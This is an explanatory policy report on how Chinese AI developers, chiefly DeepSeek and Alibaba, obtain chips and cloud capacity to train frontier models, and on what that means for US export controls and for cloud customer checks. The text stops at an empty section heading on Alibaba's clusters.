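# How Chinese developers obtain the computing power to train frontier AI models

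## What does it mean to say that frontier training depends on rented cloud capacity?

Training a large AI model takes so much computation that a developer needs thousands of specialised processors to finish in a reasonable time. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou; Alibaba and Baidu, two internet groups that also run cloud services; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and start-ups such as Moonshot AI. Many of the processors they want come from Nvidia, an American company, and since October 2022 the US government has limited what Nvidia may sell them. The developers have still continued to produce frontier models, meaning models at or near the best capability of their time.

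Where developers get their computing power matters for policy because one proposal for overseeing training only works if they rent it. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested that companies renting out chips should check who their customers are, so that a government could learn of a training run that worries it, or stop one.

### Why training takes thousands of connected chips

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds the model text in small pieces, known as tokens, and nudges the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next piece better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

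training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical but realistic model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for this work, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one H100 would need about 700 years. Ten thousand of them would finish in 26 days if none ever had to wait for the others.

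A cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work as one machine. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, for two reasons. First, the chips have to pool their corrections to the model after each training step before the next can begin, so a slow link leaves thousands of expensive processors idle. Second, a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. In a common set-up, a developer stores about 16 bytes for every parameter during training (the number itself, its latest correction and some running averages), which comes to 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters in total. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so more than 110 of them are needed to hold the model, before any are added for speed.

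Nvidia sells its chips in generations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates them by design. Hopper, from 2022, includes the H100, the H200, which has more memory, and the H800 and H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. Blackwell, from 2024, includes the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with a general-purpose processor. The newest generation is Rubin.

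The arithmetic above describes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Pre-training runs as a single job on one big cluster, whose chips must constantly exchange data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Part of it is the same kind of work on a much smaller set of examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and a grader scores them. Different machines can work on different attempts, so reinforcement learning tolerates slower links between them. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, needs only one or a few servers per copy. With enough users, it can use more computing power in total than training did, but a company can spread it across many sites and kinds of chip.

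News about a Chinese developer's access to chips may concern inference rather than training. Moonshot's reported talks about 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe concerned inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, so they are poor evidence of where Moonshot trains its models. Chinese officials also appear to distinguish between the two uses. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

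The number of chips a frontier run needs depends heavily on whether "frontier" refers to a model's capability or its training compute. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) discusses INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia over the internet. He judges that this is enough to fine-tune a frontier model (a form of post-training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That looks too strong as a general statement. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s, which are slower chips. And if a Blackwell chip does about twice the work of an H100, 2,300 of them would complete the hypothetical run above in roughly eight weeks. Tan's judgement fits the very largest runs, but a model can be near the frontier in capability without being near it in training compute.

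### Four ways to obtain capacity

A Chinese developer can buy chips and run its own cluster. If it belongs to a corporate group that runs a cloud, it can train on the group's machines. It can also rent from a domestic cloud, a Chinese company that rents out capacity in mainland China. Or it can take an overseas lease, a contract to use another company's chips outside the mainland.

| Route | Who holds the chips | Whose law binds the operator |
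|---|---|---|
| Own cluster | The developer | China's, plus local law at any site abroad |
| Group with a cloud | A parent or sister company | China's, plus local law at any site abroad |
| Domestic cloud | Another Chinese company | China's |
| Overseas lease | A company outside the developer's group | That of the host country and of the operator's home country; US export rules too if the chips fall under them |

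Chips that belong to the developer's group count as owned capacity here, even where one subsidiary bills another for their use, because for customer checks the provider and the customer are part of the same group. A developer can also combine routes. Tom's Hardware reports that MiniMax, another start-up, leases a good deal of capacity both in China and abroad.

Chinese companies can also own chips that are kept abroad. When the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences in August 2026, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Those chips would be Chinese-owned rather than leased, despite being on foreign soil.

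Chinese companies that could afford to buy chips abroad rent them there instead, mostly because of American law. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that since late 2023 the US has required a licence to send restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese group could not avoid this requirement by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so through the middle of the decade, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large arrangements of this kind.

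### The claim in four parts

The statement that frontier training depends on rented Western cloud capacity bundles together four claims:

1. Frontier developers rent their computing power.
2. They rent it from clouds.
3. Those clouds are Western.
4. The provider can therefore see who is training.

Any of these can be false even when the ones before it are true. A developer may rent without using a cloud in the ordinary sense of a company that sells computing to many customers as a service. In co-location, for example, a data centre rents out floor space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The tenant isn't renting the chips, and the landlord has little reason to know what the tenant uses them for.

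A developer may also rent from a non-Western cloud, such as a Chinese cloud or an Indonesian data centre. But "Western" is ambiguous. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, which is Western only if the word means something like "from a country allied with the United States". For policy, it is more useful to classify clouds by whose orders the operator has to obey.

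A cloud provider may not know who is using the chips it rents out, or for what. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means. A customer who wants to hide can sign through a shell company, disguise its internet address, or spread one training run over several data centres so that no single provider sees its full size. Even a provider that knows who the real customer is may not know whether the chips are training a model or serving one to users.

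Customer verification is a duty on a cloud provider to establish who its customer is. People in the field often use the banking term, know-your-customer, or KYC. It depends on all four claims at once, and one can write the dependence as a product. Let *r* be the share of frontier training compute that developers rent, *c* the share of that which comes from clouds, *w* the share of that cloud capacity whose operators answer to a Western government, and *v* the share of that last portion in which the provider correctly identifies the customer and recognises the training. Then

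share that customer checks can reach = *r* × *c* × *w* × *v*

If each factor were 80 per cent, which nobody has shown, the checks would reach about 41 per cent of frontier training. If a developer trains entirely on its own cluster, *r* is zero for that developer, and no improvement in the diligence of cloud providers makes any difference. (A government might still learn of the run from chip sales, electricity use or spies, but that is a different policy.)

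### Dependence on clouds and dependence on chips

American influence over Chinese training comes through chips as well as cloud services. A developer may depend on chips designed in the United States even if it does not depend on a Western company to operate them.

Relying on American-designed chips is distinct from relying on a Western cloud. Examples of the first without the second are easy to find. Several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, according to one unnamed person cited by CNA, and a company that runs such chips in its own data centers on the mainland uses no Western cloud. The reverse case is rarer. In 2019 Microsoft began to offer processors from Graphcore, a British designer, as a niche service on its Azure cloud, and a customer who trained on them depended on an American cloud without using an American-designed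 chip.

Dependence on foreign chips and dependence on foreign clouds also give a government different kinds of power. A government can control chips mainly when they are sold. Once a processor is running in a data center in Inner Mongolia, Washington can do little about it. Control over a cloud lasts as long as the rental, because the operator can cut the customer off. Because the two kinds of dependence are distinct, China's demand for Nvidia chips does not prove that it depends on Western clouds.

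### Controls on chip sales, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022, in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A chip fell under them if it passed two tests together, which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure later named total processing performance, or TPP:

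TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100, the chip before Hopper, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the threshold. The controls applied only to chips that met both criteria, so Nvidia could slow the links between chips and keep most of the arithmetic speed, as it did with the A800 and the H800.

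On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap. Its new rule dropped the test on links and added one on performance density, the TPP score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining smaller chips, according to Mondaq. The A800 and H800 were now off limits. In response, Nvidia introduced the H20, which has far less arithmetic speed but ample memory, making it better suited to inference than to pre-training.

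In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China too, which stopped the trade. The US relented that summer, and Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Beijing, citing security concerns, then directed local companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia halted production. Chinese developers now needed both governments' approval to buy the chips.

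In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) puts the H200 at roughly six times the power of the H20. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' measure, the decision cut the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best Nvidia could export to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule allowing the sales, with case-by-case review, testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

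Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved licences for 879,868, according to congressional data reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

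By November the obstacle was clearly on the Chinese side. Two unnamed people in CNA's report said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia's reported sales look too low for that many chips. It booked $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products sold to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and less in the quarter before. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 per chip, while server prices in the same CNA report imply about $37,000 per chip a year earlier. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, the chips came through other channels, or the two people overestimated. Other people in the report also said that Beijing had yet to approve large volumes, so the evidence of its reluctance doesn't depend on the exact figure.

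On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. According to Financial Express, Nvidia gave no public reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

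## How did DeepSeek come to train on its own clusters?

DeepSeek's first large stock of Nvidia chips came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades with computer models. Its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, now runs DeepSeek. High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, called Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021, before DeepSeek existed and before the first US export rule stopped sales of the A100 to China in October 2022.

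Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, and its engineers trained their early language models on Fire-Flyer 2, which had ten thousand processors, more than most start-ups begin with. According to The Information, DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until June 2026, when it closed a $7.4 billion funding round. Its sales were too small to pay for clusters. They came to about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025.

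### The hedge fund's cluster

In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) justify buying chips on the grounds that renting from a cloud such as Microsoft's Azure for about two years can cost as much as a dedicated cluster. Buying only saves money if the chips stay busy, so the engineers wrote a scheduler that can interrupt a job, save its state and resume it later. They credit it with making 99 per cent utilisation possible.

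Nvidia's standard product for such work was the DGX-A100, a server in which eight A100 chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link. High-Flyer instead built about 1,250 servers, each with eight A100s of a version that fits an ordinary expansion slot. Each server had one 200-gigabit network card, compared with nine in a DGX. In tests of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, the slot version reached about 83 per cent of the DGX's speed. Each server cost 60 per cent as much as a DGX and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200.

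The engineers saved on the network too. They split the cluster into two zones of about 600 servers each, with a limited number of links between them, and allowed only one job at a time to run across both. This design needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX cluster of similar size. An and colleagues give the total price only in relative units, 11,600 for their design and 23,000 for the DGX equivalent, so their cluster cost about half as much. Roughly two-thirds of the saving came from the servers and the rest from the network.

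The cheaper hardware needed more work on the software. Nvidia's library for pooling the chips' corrections after each training step ran slowly on High-Flyer's servers, so the engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce. It copies the corrections from all eight chips into the server's main memory, where the general-purpose processor adds them up and sends a single sum over the network. In tests, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library. A cloud customer could have written the same library, but would have had much less control over the network cards and wiring it was written for.

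An and colleagues count rack rental among the running costs, which suggests that the servers are in a building someone else owns, an arrangement called co-location. The whole cluster draws a little over 3 megawatts.

### What Fire-Flyer 2 could and could not train

In 2021, High-Flyer's engineers designed the cluster for image recognition and other tasks rather than for large language models. The models usually used for those tasks had fewer than a billion parameters, so each fitted easily into a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. When language models grew, the engineers added NVLink bridges that joined the chips in pairs. An and colleagues judge that the cluster then met the needs of "early-stage" language models and had reached the limit of what slot-mounted chips can do.

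In one test, DeepSeek trained its own 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. That communication limits the gain from adding chips. A training step took 10.7 seconds on 320 chips and 6.5 seconds on 640, where perfect scaling would have given 5.4. The test kept the amount of work per step fixed, which makes scaling harder on any cluster, and a bigger model would probably have scaled better.

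A rough calculation suggests that Fire-Flyer 2 had enough raw speed to train even a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An and colleagues timed a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 chips, and their result works out at about 130 trillion useful operations a second per chip. At a more cautious 100 trillion, the 4,800 chips of a single zone would have taken about 79 days to train V3.

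They would almost certainly have needed longer in practice, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total. Its experts fill many servers, and on Fire-Flyer 2 every eight chips share one network card for all traffic between servers. The engineers evidently saw this problem, because their next design, meant for mixture-of-experts models, was planned with one network card for every chip and a network that could connect up to 32,768 chips.

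### The arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3

For V3 DeepSeek used newer chips. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it wrote of "our cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs". Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800, a Hopper chip with slowed links, to China until October 2023. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for each stage of training and priced them at $2 an hour. Dividing the hours by 2,048 gives the time on the cluster:

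| Stage | H800 hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5,576,000 |

The figure of 2.664 million chip-hours is plausible. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time requires about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a good but unremarkable rate for a Hopper chip with full arithmetic speed. DeepSeek did not need secret extra chips to finish this run in two months. Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the weights, but they have to take the company's word for the number of training tokens.

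DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million by applying a rental rate of $2 an hour to a cluster that it describes as its own. If we assume for illustration that an H800 with its share of server and network cost $30,000, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million, which DeepSeek had to find before training began. At $2 an hour, rent on one chip reaches $30,000 after 15,000 hours, or about 20 months of continuous use, which is close to An and colleagues' rule of thumb of two years. So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what another company would have paid to rent the chips for this one run, but a very poor estimate of what a company must spend to be able to do such a run.

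DeepSeek warned that the figure leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. The figure would also leave out any failed attempts before the official run, though DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier saved state during the run itself. Salaries are not included either. The figure probably also omits the training of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, built for step-by-step reasoning, which DeepSeek used in post-training to pass on reasoning skills to V3. The 5,000 chip-hours look far too few to have covered both that model's training and V3's post-training.

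When DeepSeek's models shook the stock markets in January 2025, many people missed these qualifications and thought $5.6 million was the cost of the whole enterprise. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the same chip count and presents the V3 run as a continuation of the approach the company took with Fire-Flyer.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek has described two clusters, one of 10,000 A100s and one of 2,048 H800s, for a total of about 12,000 chips, but neither description is a full count of the company's chips. A developer that uses 2,048 chips for a training run may have many more running experiments or serving users. An and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers often train several models at once and that a cluster of at least tens of thousands of chips would meet their needs.

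Outside estimates are higher. The best known is 50,000 chips, but people often confuse two versions of it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but he offered no evidence. The same month SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that follows the AI hardware trade, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis presented this as its belief, and outsiders cannot check it against purchase records.

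Wang's version implies about twice as much training power as SemiAnalysis's estimate. If the remaining 30,000 chips in that estimate were H20s, and an H20 has about a sixth of the power of an H200, the mix is equivalent to about 25,000 full-strength Hopper chips for training. SemiAnalysis also wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips and shared them with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. "Access" could include rented machines, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek owned than of how much computing power it could use.

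Neither estimate contradicts the V3 report, since DeepSeek could have had 50,000 chips and trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Both estimates predate the Blackwell chips that DeepSeek allegedly acquired for its next flagship model.

### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek released that model, V4, in two sizes in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The US government, Huawei and the press have given different accounts of the hardware behind them.

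Before V4's release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Reuters story does not name V4, but the official was evidently talking about DeepSeek's next flagship model. If the official was right, DeepSeek may have violated US export controls to get the chips, as The Information had already alleged. The official would not say how the US government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

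An anonymous official made this claim without supporting evidence while Washington was debating whether to let China buy H200s. An analysis of the published weights lent it support in November 2026. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* reports that the analysis found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in V4 but could not show that DeepSeek had used only Nvidia chips.

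Huawei has said that its Ascend processors were used for part of V4-Flash's training. It sells those processors, so it has an interest in making this claim, and "part" could mean anything from a stretch of pre-training to a few rounds of reinforcement learning. Huawei's later post-training of V4-Pro is not evidence for the claim, because it started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Huawei's claim and the American one could both be true, since DeepSeek could have done most of the training on Blackwell chips and some of it on Ascends.

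Some reports went further and claimed that DeepSeek trained all of V4 on Ascend chips, which is hard to reconcile with what Liang told investors. He said that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. V4 came out months before then. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, from November, also says that the leading Chinese laboratories still relied on Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially for the intensive early part of training.

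DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains two pieces of evidence. One is a method for reducing the time that chips spend waiting while a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens between them. It splits the experts into small groups, so that the chips can compute with one group while the data for the next is in transit. DeepSeek states that it validated the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times in cases such as generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. So DeepSeek had working Ascend code for running V4, and possibly for part of its post-training, but this doesn't show that it pre-trained V4 on Ascends.

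The other piece of evidence is in the description of how DeepSeek made training exactly repeatable, so that the same inputs always give the same numbers. The engineers changed the backward pass, the stage of training that calculates corrections to the model. They describe the change in terms of "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the blocks of circuitry that do the arithmetic on its chips. Answering users doesn't involve a backward pass, so DeepSeek must have written training code for V4 with Nvidia hardware in mind. This fits the American claim and Huawei's, but does not easily fit the claim that V4 trained only on Ascends. The description doesn't show how much of the training ran on each type of chip.

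The size of the training runs doesn't show whether DeepSeek used Blackwell chips either, since it could have trained V4 without them. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At the speed DeepSeek reached on V3, the same 2,048 H800s would have needed about 160 days, and 10,000 of them about a month. These estimates ignore the changes in V4's design and leave out V4-Flash, which would add about a quarter. Blackwell chips would have made training faster and left more chips free for experiments.

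DeepSeek probably did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips, and at least some of it on Blackwells. The location of those chips is less certain. Weights may carry traces of the type of chip used but not of where it was, and Mahadik points out that some Chinese companies use Blackwells remotely in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell them. The case for Inner Mongolia rests on the official, who said only that it was likely. For customer checks, the location matters more than the type of chip. If DeepSeek used a data centre in Malaysia, the operator could have asked who the customer was, but if it ran the chips itself in Inner Mongolia, no foreign cloud company was in a position to notice the training.

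### The planned campus at Ulanqab

DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia far larger than anything it may already have there. In April 2026 it advertised several senior data-centre jobs in Ulanqab, a city with plentiful power and a suitable climate, as CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported. Bloomberg later described a site of about one gigawatt that could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That is at least 250 times the power Fire-Flyer 2 draws. DeepSeek cannot have trained V4 at this site, because it will not be running for another year or more.

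In September, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at the site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Next Web, also citing Bloomberg, wrote that nobody had disclosed the number or model of the chips, but it may have been working from an earlier story. These chips would take up only part of the campus, since one gigawatt divided among 160,000 chips is more than 6 kilowatts each, far more than a chip and its share of the cooling are likely to need.

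The same sources said that DeepSeek wanted the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them, though Huawei also offers the 950DT for training. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* lists 144 gigabytes of memory and a peak of one quadrillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the precision that DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. An H800's peak speed is about twice that, but 160,000 of the Huawei chips would together have nearly 40 times the peak speed of the cluster that trained V3. Actual training would be slower than the peak figure suggests, because that figure doesn't account for the network or for how well the software uses the chip. DeepSeek's reported reluctance to train on the 950DT may reflect problems with either.

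This capacity is still only planned, and Hardwareluxx notes that neither company has confirmed it. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill because Huawei has other customers and shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit its output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026.

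Later reports cast doubt on whether DeepSeek will reserve its Huawei chips for inference. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that DeepSeek planned to make the Ascend 950 the core training hardware for V5, its next flagship. Later that month, people familiar with the matter said in the Hindustan Times article that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. The plan may have changed since September, or the September sources may have meant only the chips bound for Ulanqab. It is unclear whether the work so far is a full pre-training run or early trials. The Hindustan Times sources said that success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training, provided DeepSeek did most of V5's training on them.

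## How does Alibaba train Qwen on the cloud it sells to others?

Alibaba, the internet group best known for its online shops, runs China's largest AI cloud and develops Qwen, a family of models that outsiders have downloaded more than three billion times. DeepSeek needed its own cluster before it could train anything, but Alibaba was already running data centres for paying customers. Its model laboratories train Qwen in those same data centres, on chips the group owns.

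### How much of the cloud does Qwen use?

Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) divides the company's AI business into two segments. AI Cloud and Compute Services contains the cloud and T-Head, the group's chip designer. AI Labs and Applications contains the model laboratories, the Qwen app and an office product called QwenWork. When one segment sells to another, the seller records the sale as revenue, and the group subtracts it from its total.

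Alibaba doesn't publish how it divides its chips between Qwen's training, Qwen's users and outside customers. On the August 2026 earnings call, a Citigroup analyst asked for a breakdown of capital spending, including the share for training. StatementDog's transcript of the call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), summarizes the reply and gives payback times but no breakdown.

Alibaba's accounts allow a rough upper limit on Qwen's share of its cloud revenue. In the June quarter, AI products brought in 12.4 billion yuan, which management put at 35 per cent of the cloud's revenue from outside customers. Outside revenue was therefore about 35 billion yuan. The whole segment took in 48.4 billion, so about 13 billion, or 27 per cent, came from inside the group. That internal revenue covers the servers behind Alibaba's shops as well as everything Qwen used. Qwen therefore accounted for at most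 about a quarter of the segment's revenue, at the prices the group charges itself.

Qwen's share of the AI chips could be much higher, because the cloud also sells storage, databases and ordinary servers. If most of the 13 billion yuan was spent on AI, Qwen used roughly as much AI capacity as all outside customers combined. It could have used even more if Alibaba charges its own laboratories less than it charges outside customers, or if the laboratories own some machines themselves.

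The laboratories' accounts are consistent with a large computing bill. Their segment had revenue of 3.3 billion yuan in the June quarter and lost 13.9 billion, so it spent about 17 billion. Management attributed the loss to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app, but that spending also includes salaries and marketing. In the September quarter, outside revenue grew 64 per cent while the segment's total revenue grew 53 per cent, according to Alibaba (2026), so sales inside the group must have grown by less than 53 per cent.

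### Who gets chips when there are too few?

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said for at least a year that capacity falls short of demand. In November 2025 he expected AI resources to stay scarce for three years, according to TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025). A year later he said that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years yet in China, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. A cloud company has an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply, but customers also paid Alibaba more in advance for cloud services in the September quarter, which they would have had less reason to do if capacity were easy to find.

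Pre-training makes the shortage harder to manage because it needs one big cluster, which a cloud company can't easily assemble from machines it has already promised to hundreds of customers. The company has to set the machines aside beforehand and give up the rental income. Inference is easier to fit in around other customers.

Wu said the best chips T-Head designs will go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to its "key deep cooperation partners", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). For inference, Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips, including some from other Chinese makers. Wu didn't name the partners, but Moonshot, in which Alibaba holds a stake, may be one, since its Kimi K3 model already runs on T-Head machines in Alibaba's cloud.

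Even Alibaba's own laboratories seem to be short of capacity. Wu said that the 2027 and 2028 expansion would make the pace of model development "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), which suggests he doesn't consider the pace fully controllable now.

### The 380 billion yuan plan

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. 饶 notes in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) that this was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years. By that November the company was saying that the sum might be too small.

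Alibaba's capital spending rose from 38.7 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2025 to 67.7 billion (about $10 billion) in the same quarter of 2026, which is more than the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its 2026 funding round. In the quarter to September 2026 Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Chief financial officer Toby Xu attributed the fall from the June quarter to the timing of purchases and denied that the company was pulling back, according to am730's *次季經調整盈利遜預期 阿里吳泳銘：AI成雲業務收入支柱*.

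These figures cover the whole group's investment and overstate the growth in AI capacity. Alibaba attributes part of the increase to higher prices for chip components and to purchases of general-purpose processors, which AI agents use to run software.

According to StatementDog's summary, Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan by August, half the planned total. The summary gets other amounts wrong (it gives the cloud's 2030 revenue target as 100 billion yuan, when management's target is $100 billion), but this one is plausible. If the count began in April 2025, the three quarters whose spending is given above or can be calculated from those figures add up to about 138 billion yuan, so the two quarters in between would have needed only 26 billion each. The September quarter brings the total to about 240 billion. At 50 billion a quarter, Alibaba would spend the rest by the middle of 2027, well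 ahead of schedule.

In September 2026, Alibaba raised its target to more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs and others put its present capacity at 4 to 6 gigawatts, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作*. But Yuan Zhiming, an Alibaba Cloud executive, described 20 gigawatts as a tenfold increase, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026), which would mean a starting point of 2 gigawatts. He was probably measuring from 2022, the base year Wu used when he first announced a tenfold goal in 2025. Either figure is hundreds of times the 3 megawatts that DeepSeek's first cluster draws, though Alibaba's data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

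Alibaba may not keep its 20-gigawatt target. According to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), the US Commerce Department published a rule on 16 November that requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they serve Chinese companies, and gives those already doing so 90 days to get one. On 17 November Yuan still told an audience in Hong Kong that Alibaba's AI spending over five years would far exceed 380 billion yuan. On 19 November Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower both the target and its investment plans. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the coming year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter.

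Wu's warning is evidence that Alibaba depends on computing capacity abroad, since a rule about foreign data centres would barely affect a company that did all its computing on its own chips in mainland China. But he cut his forecast only for cloud sales and did not announce a delay to Qwen. The rule may mainly hurt Alibaba's business with customers outside China, or it may also affect Qwen, which Alibaba has reportedly trained in part in Southeast Asia.

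### What has Alibaba published about its clusters?

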